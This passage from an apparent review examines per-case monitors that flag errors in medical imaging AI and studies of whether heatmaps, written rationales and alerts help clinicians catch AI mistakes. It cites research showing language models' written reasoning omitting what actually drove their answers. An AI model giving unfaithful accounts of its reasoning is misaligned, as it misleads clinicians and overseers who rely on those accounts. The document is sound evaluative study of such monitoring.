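Fang and colleagues therefore chose stricter thresholds, based on advice from radiologists and on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. When the product reports a bleed, the monitor alerts if no more than two of the five networks agree with it. When the product reports no bleed, the monitor alerts only if all five networks disagree with it.

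The researchers then estimated the effect of the alerts at three prevalences by resampling the scans, assuming that radiologists would correct every mistake that triggered an alert. For scans on which the product reported a bleed, alerts improved its accuracy by 4.7 percent at a prevalence of 30 percent, 11 percent at 15 percent and 38 percent at 5 percent. False alarms made up less than 1 percent of scans at each prevalence. For scans on which it reported no bleed, the improvements at the same prevalences were 3.4, 1.4 and 0.41 percent, and false alarms made up 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 percent of scans. The researchers concluded that alerts on "no bleed" results were worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30 percent.

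The comparison is clearer in numbers of scans. Combining these percentages with the product's error rates gives approximately the following for every 1,000 scans:

| Prevalence | Wrong "bleed" results with an alert | False alarms on "bleed" results | Missed bleeds with an alert | False alarms on "no bleed" results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

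Prevalence changes which of the product's results tend to be wrong. When few patients have a bleed, more than half of the "bleed" results are wrong, so a monitor's alert on one is usually right. At the same low prevalence, about 98 percent of "no bleed" results are correct even without a monitor, so there are few missed bleeds to find and many correct results that can trigger a false alarm.

But the researchers' conclusion about low prevalence seems too pessimistic. They compare the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, as though an unnecessary second look were as bad as a missed brain bleed. At a prevalence of 5 percent, a radiologist would check 18 alerts on "no bleed" results and find 4 missed bleeds, or one for every three or four false alarms. Most radiologists would surely accept that ratio. However, the Galen Second Read study suggests that it is optimistic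 to assume radiologists correct every mistake.

The bigger drawback of the strict threshold is that it leaves most missed bleeds unflagged. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the product misses about 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans, and 16 of them trigger no alert. If any disagreement triggered an alert, the monitor would catch about 16 of the 20, but it would also raise roughly 410 false alarms on "no bleed" results, or about 26 for each missed bleed it caught. Issuing an alert when four of the five networks disagree might be a good compromise, but the published figures do not show how well it would work.

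Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the method more favorably. It applies the 38 percent improvement to images with a bleed, but the figure is for scans on which the product reported one. It also says emergency departments benefit from alerts on negative results, but Fang and colleagues found a bleed in only 6.5 percent of emergency scans at their hospital, compared with 35 percent of inpatient scans. A hospital should therefore measure prevalence in each department before choosing a threshold.

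The monitor may also work better for some patients than for others. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports differences by sex, age and race and attributes them to training data that did not adequately represent all groups.

### Shared failure

In the test, all five networks agreed with the product's wrong answer on 138 scans, so the monitor failed along with the software it was checking. In 117 of these scans, the product had missed a bleed. In such cases, the monitor is worse than having none if the radiologist looks less carefully because the networks all agree.

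All five networks missed 117 of the 532 bleeds that the product missed. If each network had missed 40 percent of bleeds, like the product, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five would miss a particular bleed would have been 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. They would then have shared about 5 of the product's misses.

The mistakes were related because some scans are hard for any software. Most of the shared failures involved extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, and Fang and colleagues note that radiologists find such scans difficult too. The networks and the product may also have learned from some of the same images. The developer does not disclose its training data, so the researchers could not tell whether it had used the public collection they trained the monitor on.

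A monitor that makes different mistakes from the software can catch more of its errors than a more accurate monitor that makes the same ones. Suppose a prostate program misses 5 of 100 cancers. One monitor misses 20, but for unrelated reasons, so on average it recognises 4 of the program's 5 missed cancers. A second, more accurate monitor misses only 3, but all of them are among the program's 5, so it recognises only 2. However, the first monitor would also disagree with the program on many cancers that the program had found, so reviewing its alerts would take more time.

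Agreement between AI products can increase without any improvement in accuracy. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial products that detect consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, on chest X-rays. Between May and June 2020, the difference between the first and third products' scores fell from 0.515 to 0.173, where 0 means identical distributions. The researchers, who work for an Indian radiology AI company, suspect that the third product had always reported consolidation too often, so its results resembled the others' more closely once COVID-19 made consolidation common.

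A laboratory that wants an independent monitor should ask the developers of both the product and the monitor where their training slides came from, who labelled them and whether the two programs use the same foundation model. It should then test both programs on difficult local cases and count how often they are wrong on the same case, because two programs can each be highly accurate and still fail together.

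Even five unrelated networks may fail together if they all receive the same bad image. In the blurred-scan case, all five might classify the slide as benign, so a laboratory that uses such a monitor still needs a separate check on image quality.

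## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

An alert gives the pathologist a reason to doubt an AI output, but the pathologist still has to work out whether the output is wrong. Explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice in most of the experiments that included it, although many developers and regulators hope they will help. Clinicians usually like explanations and say they understand the software better with them.

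### Two kinds of explanation on one slide

An explanation of an AI output concerns the diagnosis, such as why the software rated a core suspicious. An explanation of an alert concerns the reliability of that rating. Suppose a prostate core contains a cluster of small, crowded glands, and the software rates it suspicious for cancer. The glands are actually benign. They are an overgrowth called adenosis, which can look like low-grade cancer but keeps at least part of the outer layer of basal cells that cancer lacks. The pathologist might see any of these:

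| Explanation | On this slide |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red over the crowded glands |
| Counterfactual image (a version altered just enough to change the AI output) | The same glands, larger and further apart, with the rating "benign" |
| Similar past cases | Three training slides with small, crowded glands, all labelled cancer |
| Written rationale | "Small, crowded glands without basal cells, consistent with Gleason pattern 3" |
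| Explanation of an alert | "Two of five independent networks rate this core benign. Few training slides resemble it." |

A heatmap can highlight the right glands even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. A pathologist should look closely at those glands whether or not they are cancerous, so the same heatmap could accompany a correct or an incorrect output. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to assessing explanations, similarly warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap.

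The reason lies in how a program draws the map. Grad-CAM, the most common method, uses the network's last set of feature grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. It gives each grid a weight, *w*, according to how much the cancer score would rise if that grid's values rose. At each location, it multiplies the grids' values, *A*, by their weights, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero:

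heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

If one grid has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8, and another has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −0.5, the heat is 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. The pathologist sees a red patch that stands for 0.67 but can't see which patterns produced it. Crowding, dark nuclei or a fold in the tissue could each give the same colour.

A heatmap is even less useful when the software misses a cancer. Galen Second Read shows no heatmap for slides it rates unlikely to contain cancer, and a map of the cancer score would probably be blank at the missed spot.

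The written rationale, that the glands have no basal cells, is easier to check because an extra stain would show that some of them do. But a hurried pathologist may find a fluent sentence in familiar terms more convincing than a patch of colour. The pathologist can also compare this case with the similar cases, but if the training set contained no adenosis, the closest matches will all be cancers. Only the explanation of the alert gives the pathologist a reason to suspect the software.

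### Whether explanations reveal the software's reasons

Explanations are meant to reveal the software's reasons so that clinicians can judge them and reject outputs that rest on bad ones. An explanation can do this only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits a clinician's own view. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) measured plausibility by asking six neurosurgeons how closely the highlighted areas of brain scans matched their clinical judgement. A heatmap painted by an expert would score very well on that question but would reveal nothing about the software.

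One way to test a heatmap's faithfulness is to cover the region it marks and run the software again. If the cancer score drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the region probably mattered. If it drops only to 0.88, the heatmap is misleading. The test isn't perfect, because a blank patch makes the slide unlike the images the software was trained on, which could itself change the score.

Some methods fail a more basic test, which is whether their saliency maps change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they could not have explained the network's decision. Grad-CAM passed the test.

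Written rationales can also leave out what influenced a model's answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

Developers can also make an explanation less faithful by trying to improve it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, added explanations to software that recommends insulin doses in a Shanghai hospital. Their program lists the facts about the patient that pushed the dose up or down. It chooses the list by minimising, in simplified form:

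mismatch with the dosing software + *λ* × conflict with medical rules

A larger *λ* makes the explanation agree more with medical knowledge, regardless of what the dosing software did. One patient's lunchtime dose had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which is medically wrong. After the researchers added their rules, the explanation treated it as a reason to raise the dose.

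Three specialists judged 74.3 percent of the items in the explanations fully correct after rules were used to revise them, up from 52.5 percent. But the rules left the dosing software unchanged. If the original explanations accurately described how the software worked, revising them hid a fault that a doctor would have wanted to know about.

### Whether clinicians can judge the reasons

The only detailed evidence from prostate pathology concerns pathologists' opinions of heatmaps. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) showed five types of heatmap to 15 pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, who completed 44 evaluations of 10 slides. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, came first, with a score of 3.95 out of 5 for marking the relevant regions. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful.

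Manz and colleagues chose slides on which the software's grades were generally accurate, so the pathologists had few errors to catch. The pathologists also seemed to find the heatmaps hard to interpret. Some had trouble telling the heatmap from the software's grades, because red marked areas important to the software's output in the heatmap but high-grade cancer in the grades.

One of the two Grad-CAM overlays was also inverted by mistake, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least. Pathologists still ranked Grad-CAM second of the five methods, though they may have ignored the faulty overlay, since they preferred the other one in 33 of the 44 evaluations. Guided backpropagation scored 3.14 out of 5 for being transparent and understandable, even though it can produce nearly the same map from a random network. Ratings like these are a poor way to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

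Clinicians in other specialties have similar difficulties. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. The review also mentions an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

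Explanations in pathologists' own terms might be easier to judge, and *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024) takes this approach. But pathologists' agreement on the detailed features behind a grade can be poor. For one feature, agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.79 across 14 groups, and for several others they were mostly near zero, though scores can be low simply because a feature is rare. Even so, it is hard for a pathologist to reject a grade on the grounds that the software misidentified a feature if colleagues cannot agree on whether that feature is present.

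### Whether clinicians reject more wrong outputs

Ud Din and colleagues found that most studies reported benefits, except when researchers looked at safety, which usually meant testing how clinicians responded to wrong AI advice:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
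| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Of the other four safety studies, two found that explanations reduced safety, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The row on diagnostic decisions overstates the evidence for explanations, because some studies compared clinicians who had both AI and explanations with clinicians who had neither. Any improvement in those studies could have come from the AI's answer alone.

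The largest careful study of heatmaps on brain scans, *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of the heatmap separately from the effect of the AI's answer. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time by themselves, 87.7 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 88.5 percent after also seeing a heatmap. The last increase could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was 88.0 percent accurate, about the same as the neurosurgeons who had seen both its answer and the heatmap.

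The last increase amounts to about 7 of the 875 readings. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31 percent of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong. Thirteen corrections and six new errors would produce both figures. Heatmaps that prompt some corrections and some new errors could still be worthwhile, but the study was far too small to establish that.

An earlier experiment tested what happens when the software is badly wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes this work by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. They then saw some cases with an ordinary AI and others with one that the researchers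 had deliberately biased. A random half also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy was:

| | AI output only | AI output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased AI, though this could be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even that gain would leave more than a third of the loss. Jabbour's view was that explanations help only if clinicians understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

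Two other studies in the review had similar results. In one, heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make 92 radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions on mammograms. In the other, a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

Results from real clinical care conflict. Heatmaps and AI predictions did not change how 45 emergency physicians diagnosed COVID-19 pneumonia, but explainable software improved the diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries in a study at three centres.

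### Written reasoning from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and all of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, an old model by 2026 standards. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

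Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed its diagnoses make this doubtful:

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
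| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Radiologists who saw detailed reasoning followed the AI's wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw only its answer. They did better only than radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, which may have discouraged that group from considering others. Radiologists who saw reasoning also followed correct diagnoses as readily when the reasoning contained errors as when it was sound, which suggests they were not checking each step.

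Part of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. But that comparison leaves out many informative cases, and the results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy. Perhaps radiologists who see the reasoning accept good advice that they would otherwise have ignored. That would be valuable, since under-reliance is common, but it would not protect patients from the software's mistakes.

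### Faulty explanations of good advice

He and colleagues looked at the opposite problem, a bad explanation attached to useful advice. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for the same 40 patients three times, at least a week apart. Their average difference from an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units without AI, then 1.01 with the AI's recommendation and 0.89 with the recommendation and an explanation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and some of the improvement may reflect practice, since the clinicians had seen the patients before. Their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then 8.5 out of 10.

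For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that the listed facts no longer matched their supposed effects. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes became a harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

He and colleagues see this as evidence that poor explanations are dangerous. It could also mean that clinicians noticed the explanations made no sense and sensibly trusted the AI less. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a drop in confidence alone would have lowered it. In either case, a faulty explanation can lead clinicians to disregard good advice, so developers should test the explanations as carefully as the recommended doses.

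### Similar cases and arguments on both sides

The two favourable safety studies in the review used explanations that made clinicians compare possibilities. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In the other, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the adenosis example, this method might present the crowded glands as evidence for cancer and the remaining basal cells as evidence against it.

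Ud Din and colleagues consider such methods more promising than heatmaps because they make clinicians weigh alternatives. This is plausible but far from established. Both studies were small, and the strongest study of counterfactual images, with 118 participants, tested people without medical expertise. The review rated 31 of its 51 studies as having a high risk of bias. It also found no studies that followed clinicians over time and almost none that measured what happened to patients.

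Many studies with favourable results could not have shown whether clinicians missed AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct AI advice. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with heatmaps, but they had always read the same scans without heatmaps first, so the second look itself might have helped.

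### Whether patients are owed an explanation

Some philosophers and lawyers think medical AI should be explainable even if explanations do not make diagnoses more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. The two most influential authors were the philosophers Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the basic principles of medical ethics, and Alex John London, who puts accuracy first.

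London argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that convincing explanations have often been wrong. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer on the plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, which trials later refuted. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because it is easier to understand will harm some patients who would have done well with the more accurate one.

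Floridi's side replies that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug such as lithium at least knows why this patient should get it, and can notice if the patient is unlike the people in the drug's trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an AI's training data. But the doctor can do this only if the developer publishes a good description of the data, and many developers don't.

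Supporters of explanations also cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so using the model to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. London points out that the model had correctly predicted what happened under existing treatment. But its testers had to see what it had learned to know that it was unsuitable for deciding who needed intensive care. This is a good argument for explanations during development, when experts have time to study many cases, but a weaker one for showing a heatmap to a pathologist who has many cases waiting.

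Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument against requiring explainability. If *E* is the set of explainable programs and *A* is the set of all programs, then *E* is part of *A*, so:

best accuracy in *E* ≤ best accuracy in *A*

The inequality is correct but proves little, because developers never find the best possible program and the diagnosis depends on the software and the pathologist together. A slightly less accurate program could lead to better diagnoses if its mistakes were easier to notice. The argument also does not apply to a heatmap added to a finished program, which doesn't change the program's output.

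People also disagree about what informed consent requires. Some say patients cannot make an informed choice unless someone can explain how the software reached its result, while others say patients need to know the risks and benefits, as they do with any test. For cancer detection, the pathologist can usually resolve this by explaining what the tissue shows. The pathologist cannot do this for a ten-year risk estimate from ArteraAI Prostate, because nobody can read the number off the slide. A patient deciding whether to have surgery has a stronger claim to know what influenced the estimate and how well it has worked for similar men.

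European law does not clearly require an explanation of each AI-assisted diagnosis. The EU's data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes how a company used their data. But these rules concern decisions made solely by a machine. They probably don't apply if a pathologist examines the slide before sign-out, but they might if the pathologist signs whatever the software reports. The AI Act also creates a right to an explanation, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Cancer detection software is classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so this right does not cover it.

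Blackman and Veerapen conclude that neither ethics nor law requires explanations when a clinician makes the final decision, although they reject unexplainable software that decides by itself. Their conclusion depends on the clinician effectively checking the software's output. If pathologists mostly follow the software, giving them the final decision makes less difference than it seems, but the experiments give little reason to think that adding a heatmap would make them check the output more effectively.

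### Explanations of alerts

None of these experiments compared the same alert with and without a reason. Ud Din and colleagues classified only 2 of their 51 studies as using explanations based on uncertainty. The closest study to such a comparison is *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, which showed surgeons a single image from pituitary surgery with five kinds of extra information. These included a score and a map of the AI's certainty, and measures of how closely the image resembled others. The study surveyed surgeons' views, so it could not show whether they would notice more mistakes.

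Explanations of alerts may work better. A pathologist can check an explanation such as "The left end of this core is out of focus" in seconds, and it suggests what to do next. It also gives the pathologist no reason to accept the software's diagnosis. But many alerts are harder to explain usefully. If a monitor issues an alert because a slide's embedding is far from those of the training slides, the true explanation is a large distance between lists of numbers. A developer might translate this into "unusual gland pattern", which is easier to understand but may be wrong. A reason can also make an alert easier to dismiss, for example if the pathologist assumes that a little blur cannot matter.

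The wording of an alert may matter as much as its content. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Some saw output from an AI that the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men. When the AI recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it did not. When it only flagged a risk of violence, this had no detectable effect, and the clinicians' decisions remained unbiased.

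The milder wording also weakened good advice. With an unbiased AI, a recommendation multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.7, but a flag multiplied them by only 1.6. A laboratory might prefer a flag such as "part of this core is out of focus" to a recommendation such as "reject this output" because the flag leaves the decision to the pathologist, but more pathologists might ignore it.

A useful experiment would randomly give pathologists an alert alone, an alert with its true reason, or an alert with a reason taken from another case. If the reason from another case worked as well as the true one, the pathologists would be responding to the extra text instead of its content. The experiment would need to include both correct and incorrect AI outputs, and to count the correct diagnoses that pathologists abandoned as well as the errors they caught.

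## Whether per-case monitoring reduces harm to patients

A monitor prevents harm only if the AI output is wrong, the pathologist would otherwise have accepted it, and an alert leads the pathologist to correct the diagnosis. The correction must also improve the patient's treatment, which it does not always do. Each condition excludes some cases, so a monitor that catches most of the software's errors may still help very few patients.

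### From an alert to better treatment

The table follows 1,000 cases through these steps. All the percentages are assumptions, but the 77 percent matches the share of errors that Stanford's monitor for head CT software caught at its most sensitive setting.

| Step | Assumed share | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI output is wrong | 5% of 1,000 | 50 |
| The pathologist would have accepted it | 20% | 10 |
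| The monitor issues an alert | 77% | 7.7 |
| The pathologist corrects the diagnosis | 50% | 3.9 |
| The correction improves treatment | 25% | 1.0 |

About one patient in 1,000 benefits. The 20 percent figure lies between the results of two experiments described earlier, in which dermatologists gave up a correct answer for wrong AI advice 14 percent of the time and endoscopists did so 29 percent of the time. The assumption that pathologists correct half of the errors may be optimistic, since pathologists in the Galen Second Read study corrected their readings of only about a third of the positive slides they had missed.

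The shares can be multiplied only if each one covers the cases that remain after the previous step. The 77 percent figure covers all of the CT program's errors, but an error that would fool a pathologist is probably also harder than average for a monitor to catch. If the monitor caught only 40 percent of those errors, it would help one patient in 2,000.

The share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept can also change. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30 percent of the software's positive results, but only 12 percent by the second year. If they also came to accept a larger share of the wrong results, there would have been more harm for a monitor to prevent in the second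 year than in the first.

The monitor could make pathologists less careful when it gives no alert. In the example, it gives no alert for 11.5 of the 50 wrong outputs. If pathologists accepted 30 percent of these instead of 20 percent because they trusted the monitor, they would make about one more error. If such errors affected treatment at the same rate as the others, this would cancel more than a quarter of the benefit.

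### False alarms, delays and extra tests

Monitoring caught 77 percent of the CT program's errors but also raised alerts on 36 percent of its correct results. At that rate, the 950 correct outputs in the example would produce about 342 false alarms. The alerts on wrong outputs would bring the total to about 380. If each alert takes three minutes, pathologists would spend 19 hours on them to help one patient.

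False alarms can also do harm. If pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis after 1 in 100 false alarms, and a quarter of these mistakes made treatment worse, 0.9 patients per 1,000 would be harmed, nearly as many as the monitor helps. A rate of 1 in 100 is plausible. In the endoscopy experiment, doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis in 11 of roughly 640 cases in which the AI agreed with them and there was no alert.

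A stricter threshold would reduce this harm but also catch fewer errors. The balance may also depend on who responds to the alerts. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, warns that junior doctors may gain most from correct alerts but also suffer most from wrong ones.

In pathology, a doubtful case often leads to an extra stain, which can delay the report by a day or more. Sometimes it leads to another biopsy, which carries a risk of bleeding and infection. But more tests are not always worse. In the collapsed-lung study, the AI redirected the use of CT scans instead of reducing it. Moving a scan from a patient who does not need it to one who does is an improvement, even though the total number of scans stays the same. A fair assessment has to include which patients had the extra tests and what the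 tests found.

### The lack of a direct trial

Searches of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and of a large preprint server found no trial that randomly showed or hid a per-case monitor's alerts and measured harm to patients. Such a trial may be under way with nothing published yet.

Even for ordinary medical AI, researchers seldom measure harm. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that researchers rarely planned to measure false positives, automation bias or the burden of alerts. It rated the certainty of evidence on outcomes that matter to patients as low. In *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026) mapped 2,892 papers and placed prostate pathology among the uses closest to supervised introduction, but cautioned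 that greater accuracy or faster reading does not prove that patients benefit.

The best available evidence comes from studies of software that checks or assists clinicians, whereas a per-case monitor checks other software. These studies can show how often clinicians act on a warning and how often a corrected diagnosis changes treatment, but not how often a monitor would catch AI errors that a pathologist was about to accept.

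### Articulate Pro: prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant study, Articulate Pro, which took place in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Specialist pathologists used the AI software Paige Prostate on real patients' biopsies. The study covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI. Pathologists first worked without the software, then used it as a second read, and finally as a concurrent read.

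The second-read stage included 386 cases at two of the hospitals. The pathologist completed a diagnosis, ordering any extra stains or opinions as usual, and locked it in a study database before opening the AI output. If the diagnosis and the AI output differed on whether the patient had cancer, or on the highest grade group, the pathologist usually had to order a stain or consult a colleague before sign-out. Differences between grade groups 4 and 5 did not count, because they seldom affect immediate treatment.

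This process changed 21 diagnoses (5.4 percent). In 19 of them, the patient already had a cancer diagnosis and only the grade changed, 12 times upwards and 7 times downwards. A local board of pathologists and treating doctors judged that 5 of the 21 changes (1.3 percent of all cases) could have affected the patient's management:

| Change | Possible effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benign to grade group 1 cancer | Regular monitoring of a known cancer | Monitoring |
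| Benign to suspicious but not conclusive | Earlier repeat biopsy if PSA rises | PSA tests |
| Group 3 to group 2 | Monitoring became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Group 3 to group 4 | Treatment became more likely | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Group 2 to group 3 | Monitoring was no longer offered | Surgery |

The five patients may not all have benefited. The man whose grade fell from 3 to 2 chose treatment anyway. The man with the newly found grade group 1 cancer may gain from monitoring, or he may spend years having tests for a tumour that would never have hurt him. The study did not follow patients long enough to tell. With only five such changes, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 percent.

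Browning and colleagues estimate that AI could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year across the UK. By the same calculation, the changes might affect management for only about 900 to 1,300 of them. However, the pathologists in the study were specialists, and the software might lead to more corrections in generalists' reports.

#### Whether the software or the second look made the difference

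In 10 of the 19 regraded cases, the final grade was not the one the AI had suggested. In two of these cases, the AI suggested a higher grade than the pathologist had given, and the final grade was lower than both. The software had prompted a second review, but the colleague who reviewed the case reached a different conclusion from the AI's.

This is encouraging for per-case monitoring, because an alert only has to send the right cases for another look. But a second look at other cases might have done as much good. The protocol required a second look at 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose to get one for another 16. About 13 percent of these 158 checks changed the diagnosis. In the published studies of ordinary second reviews described earlier, the two pathologists disagreed in a median of 18 percent of cases, though the studies defined disagreement in many ways. Articulate Pro had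 no group of cases that got a second look without AI, so it can't show how much the software helped by choosing which cases to check.

The checking also took a lot of work. About one second look in every 32 led to a change that might have affected patient management. The third hospital completed only 11 second-read cases before abandoning that stage because data entry and compulsory checks took too long.

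#### A pathologist who knew that the AI was coming

One of the five important changes might have happened without the software. The pathologist had seen the tiny cancer, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an extra stain. The pathologist expected the AI to flag the spot next, and so locked in a benign diagnosis. The AI did flag it, and the stain helped establish that it was cancer. Browning and colleagues write that the pathologist would have ordered the stain if no AI check had been coming.

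The study counted a cancer as found with AI help although the pathologist had only postponed the decision. If the software had missed the spot, the patient might have received a benign report. This is a single case, but it is direct evidence that a second read can affect the first opinion, which is supposed to be independent of it. A pathologist who expects a monitor to catch the AI's mistakes might become less careful in the same way.

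#### A reference diagnosis made with AI

Browning and colleagues also measured the software's accuracy against the final signed diagnosis, which the pathologist had made after seeing the AI output. The software therefore influenced the standard used to judge it. If the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer, the study counted the AI's benign result as correct. Anyone who gave a second opinion also knew what the first pathologist and the software had concluded.

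The software flagged 22 of the 65 cases with a benign final diagnosis in the second-read stage and 13 of 127 in the concurrent stage. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases probably explains the difference. Alternatively, pathologists who saw the AI output from the start may have agreed with it more often, which would make the software look more accurate even if it had not improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a reference diagnosis made without AI.

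The concurrent stage did save work. The share of cases with extra stains fell from 39 to 24 percent at one hospital, from 26 to 14 percent at another and from 40 to 21 percent at the third. One hospital also issued reports 30 hours sooner on average, while the other two had no statistically significant change in reporting time. The study compared these results with an earlier period, so other changes could have contributed. As with the similar drop in Antwerp, it is unclear whether using fewer stains was safe, because the study did not independently check the cases without extra stains. Paige, which makes the software, helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

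### CONFIDENT-B: small metastases in lymph nodes

Some laboratories already have a reliable check on both the pathologist and the software. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes CONFIDENT-B, a trial in Utrecht with 190 specimens of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a breast cancer is likely to spread. The researchers assigned specimens to AI assistance or ordinary reading by calendar period, not at random. In both groups, the laboratory applied a special stain to check for missed cancer whenever the pathologist found none on the ordinary slides.

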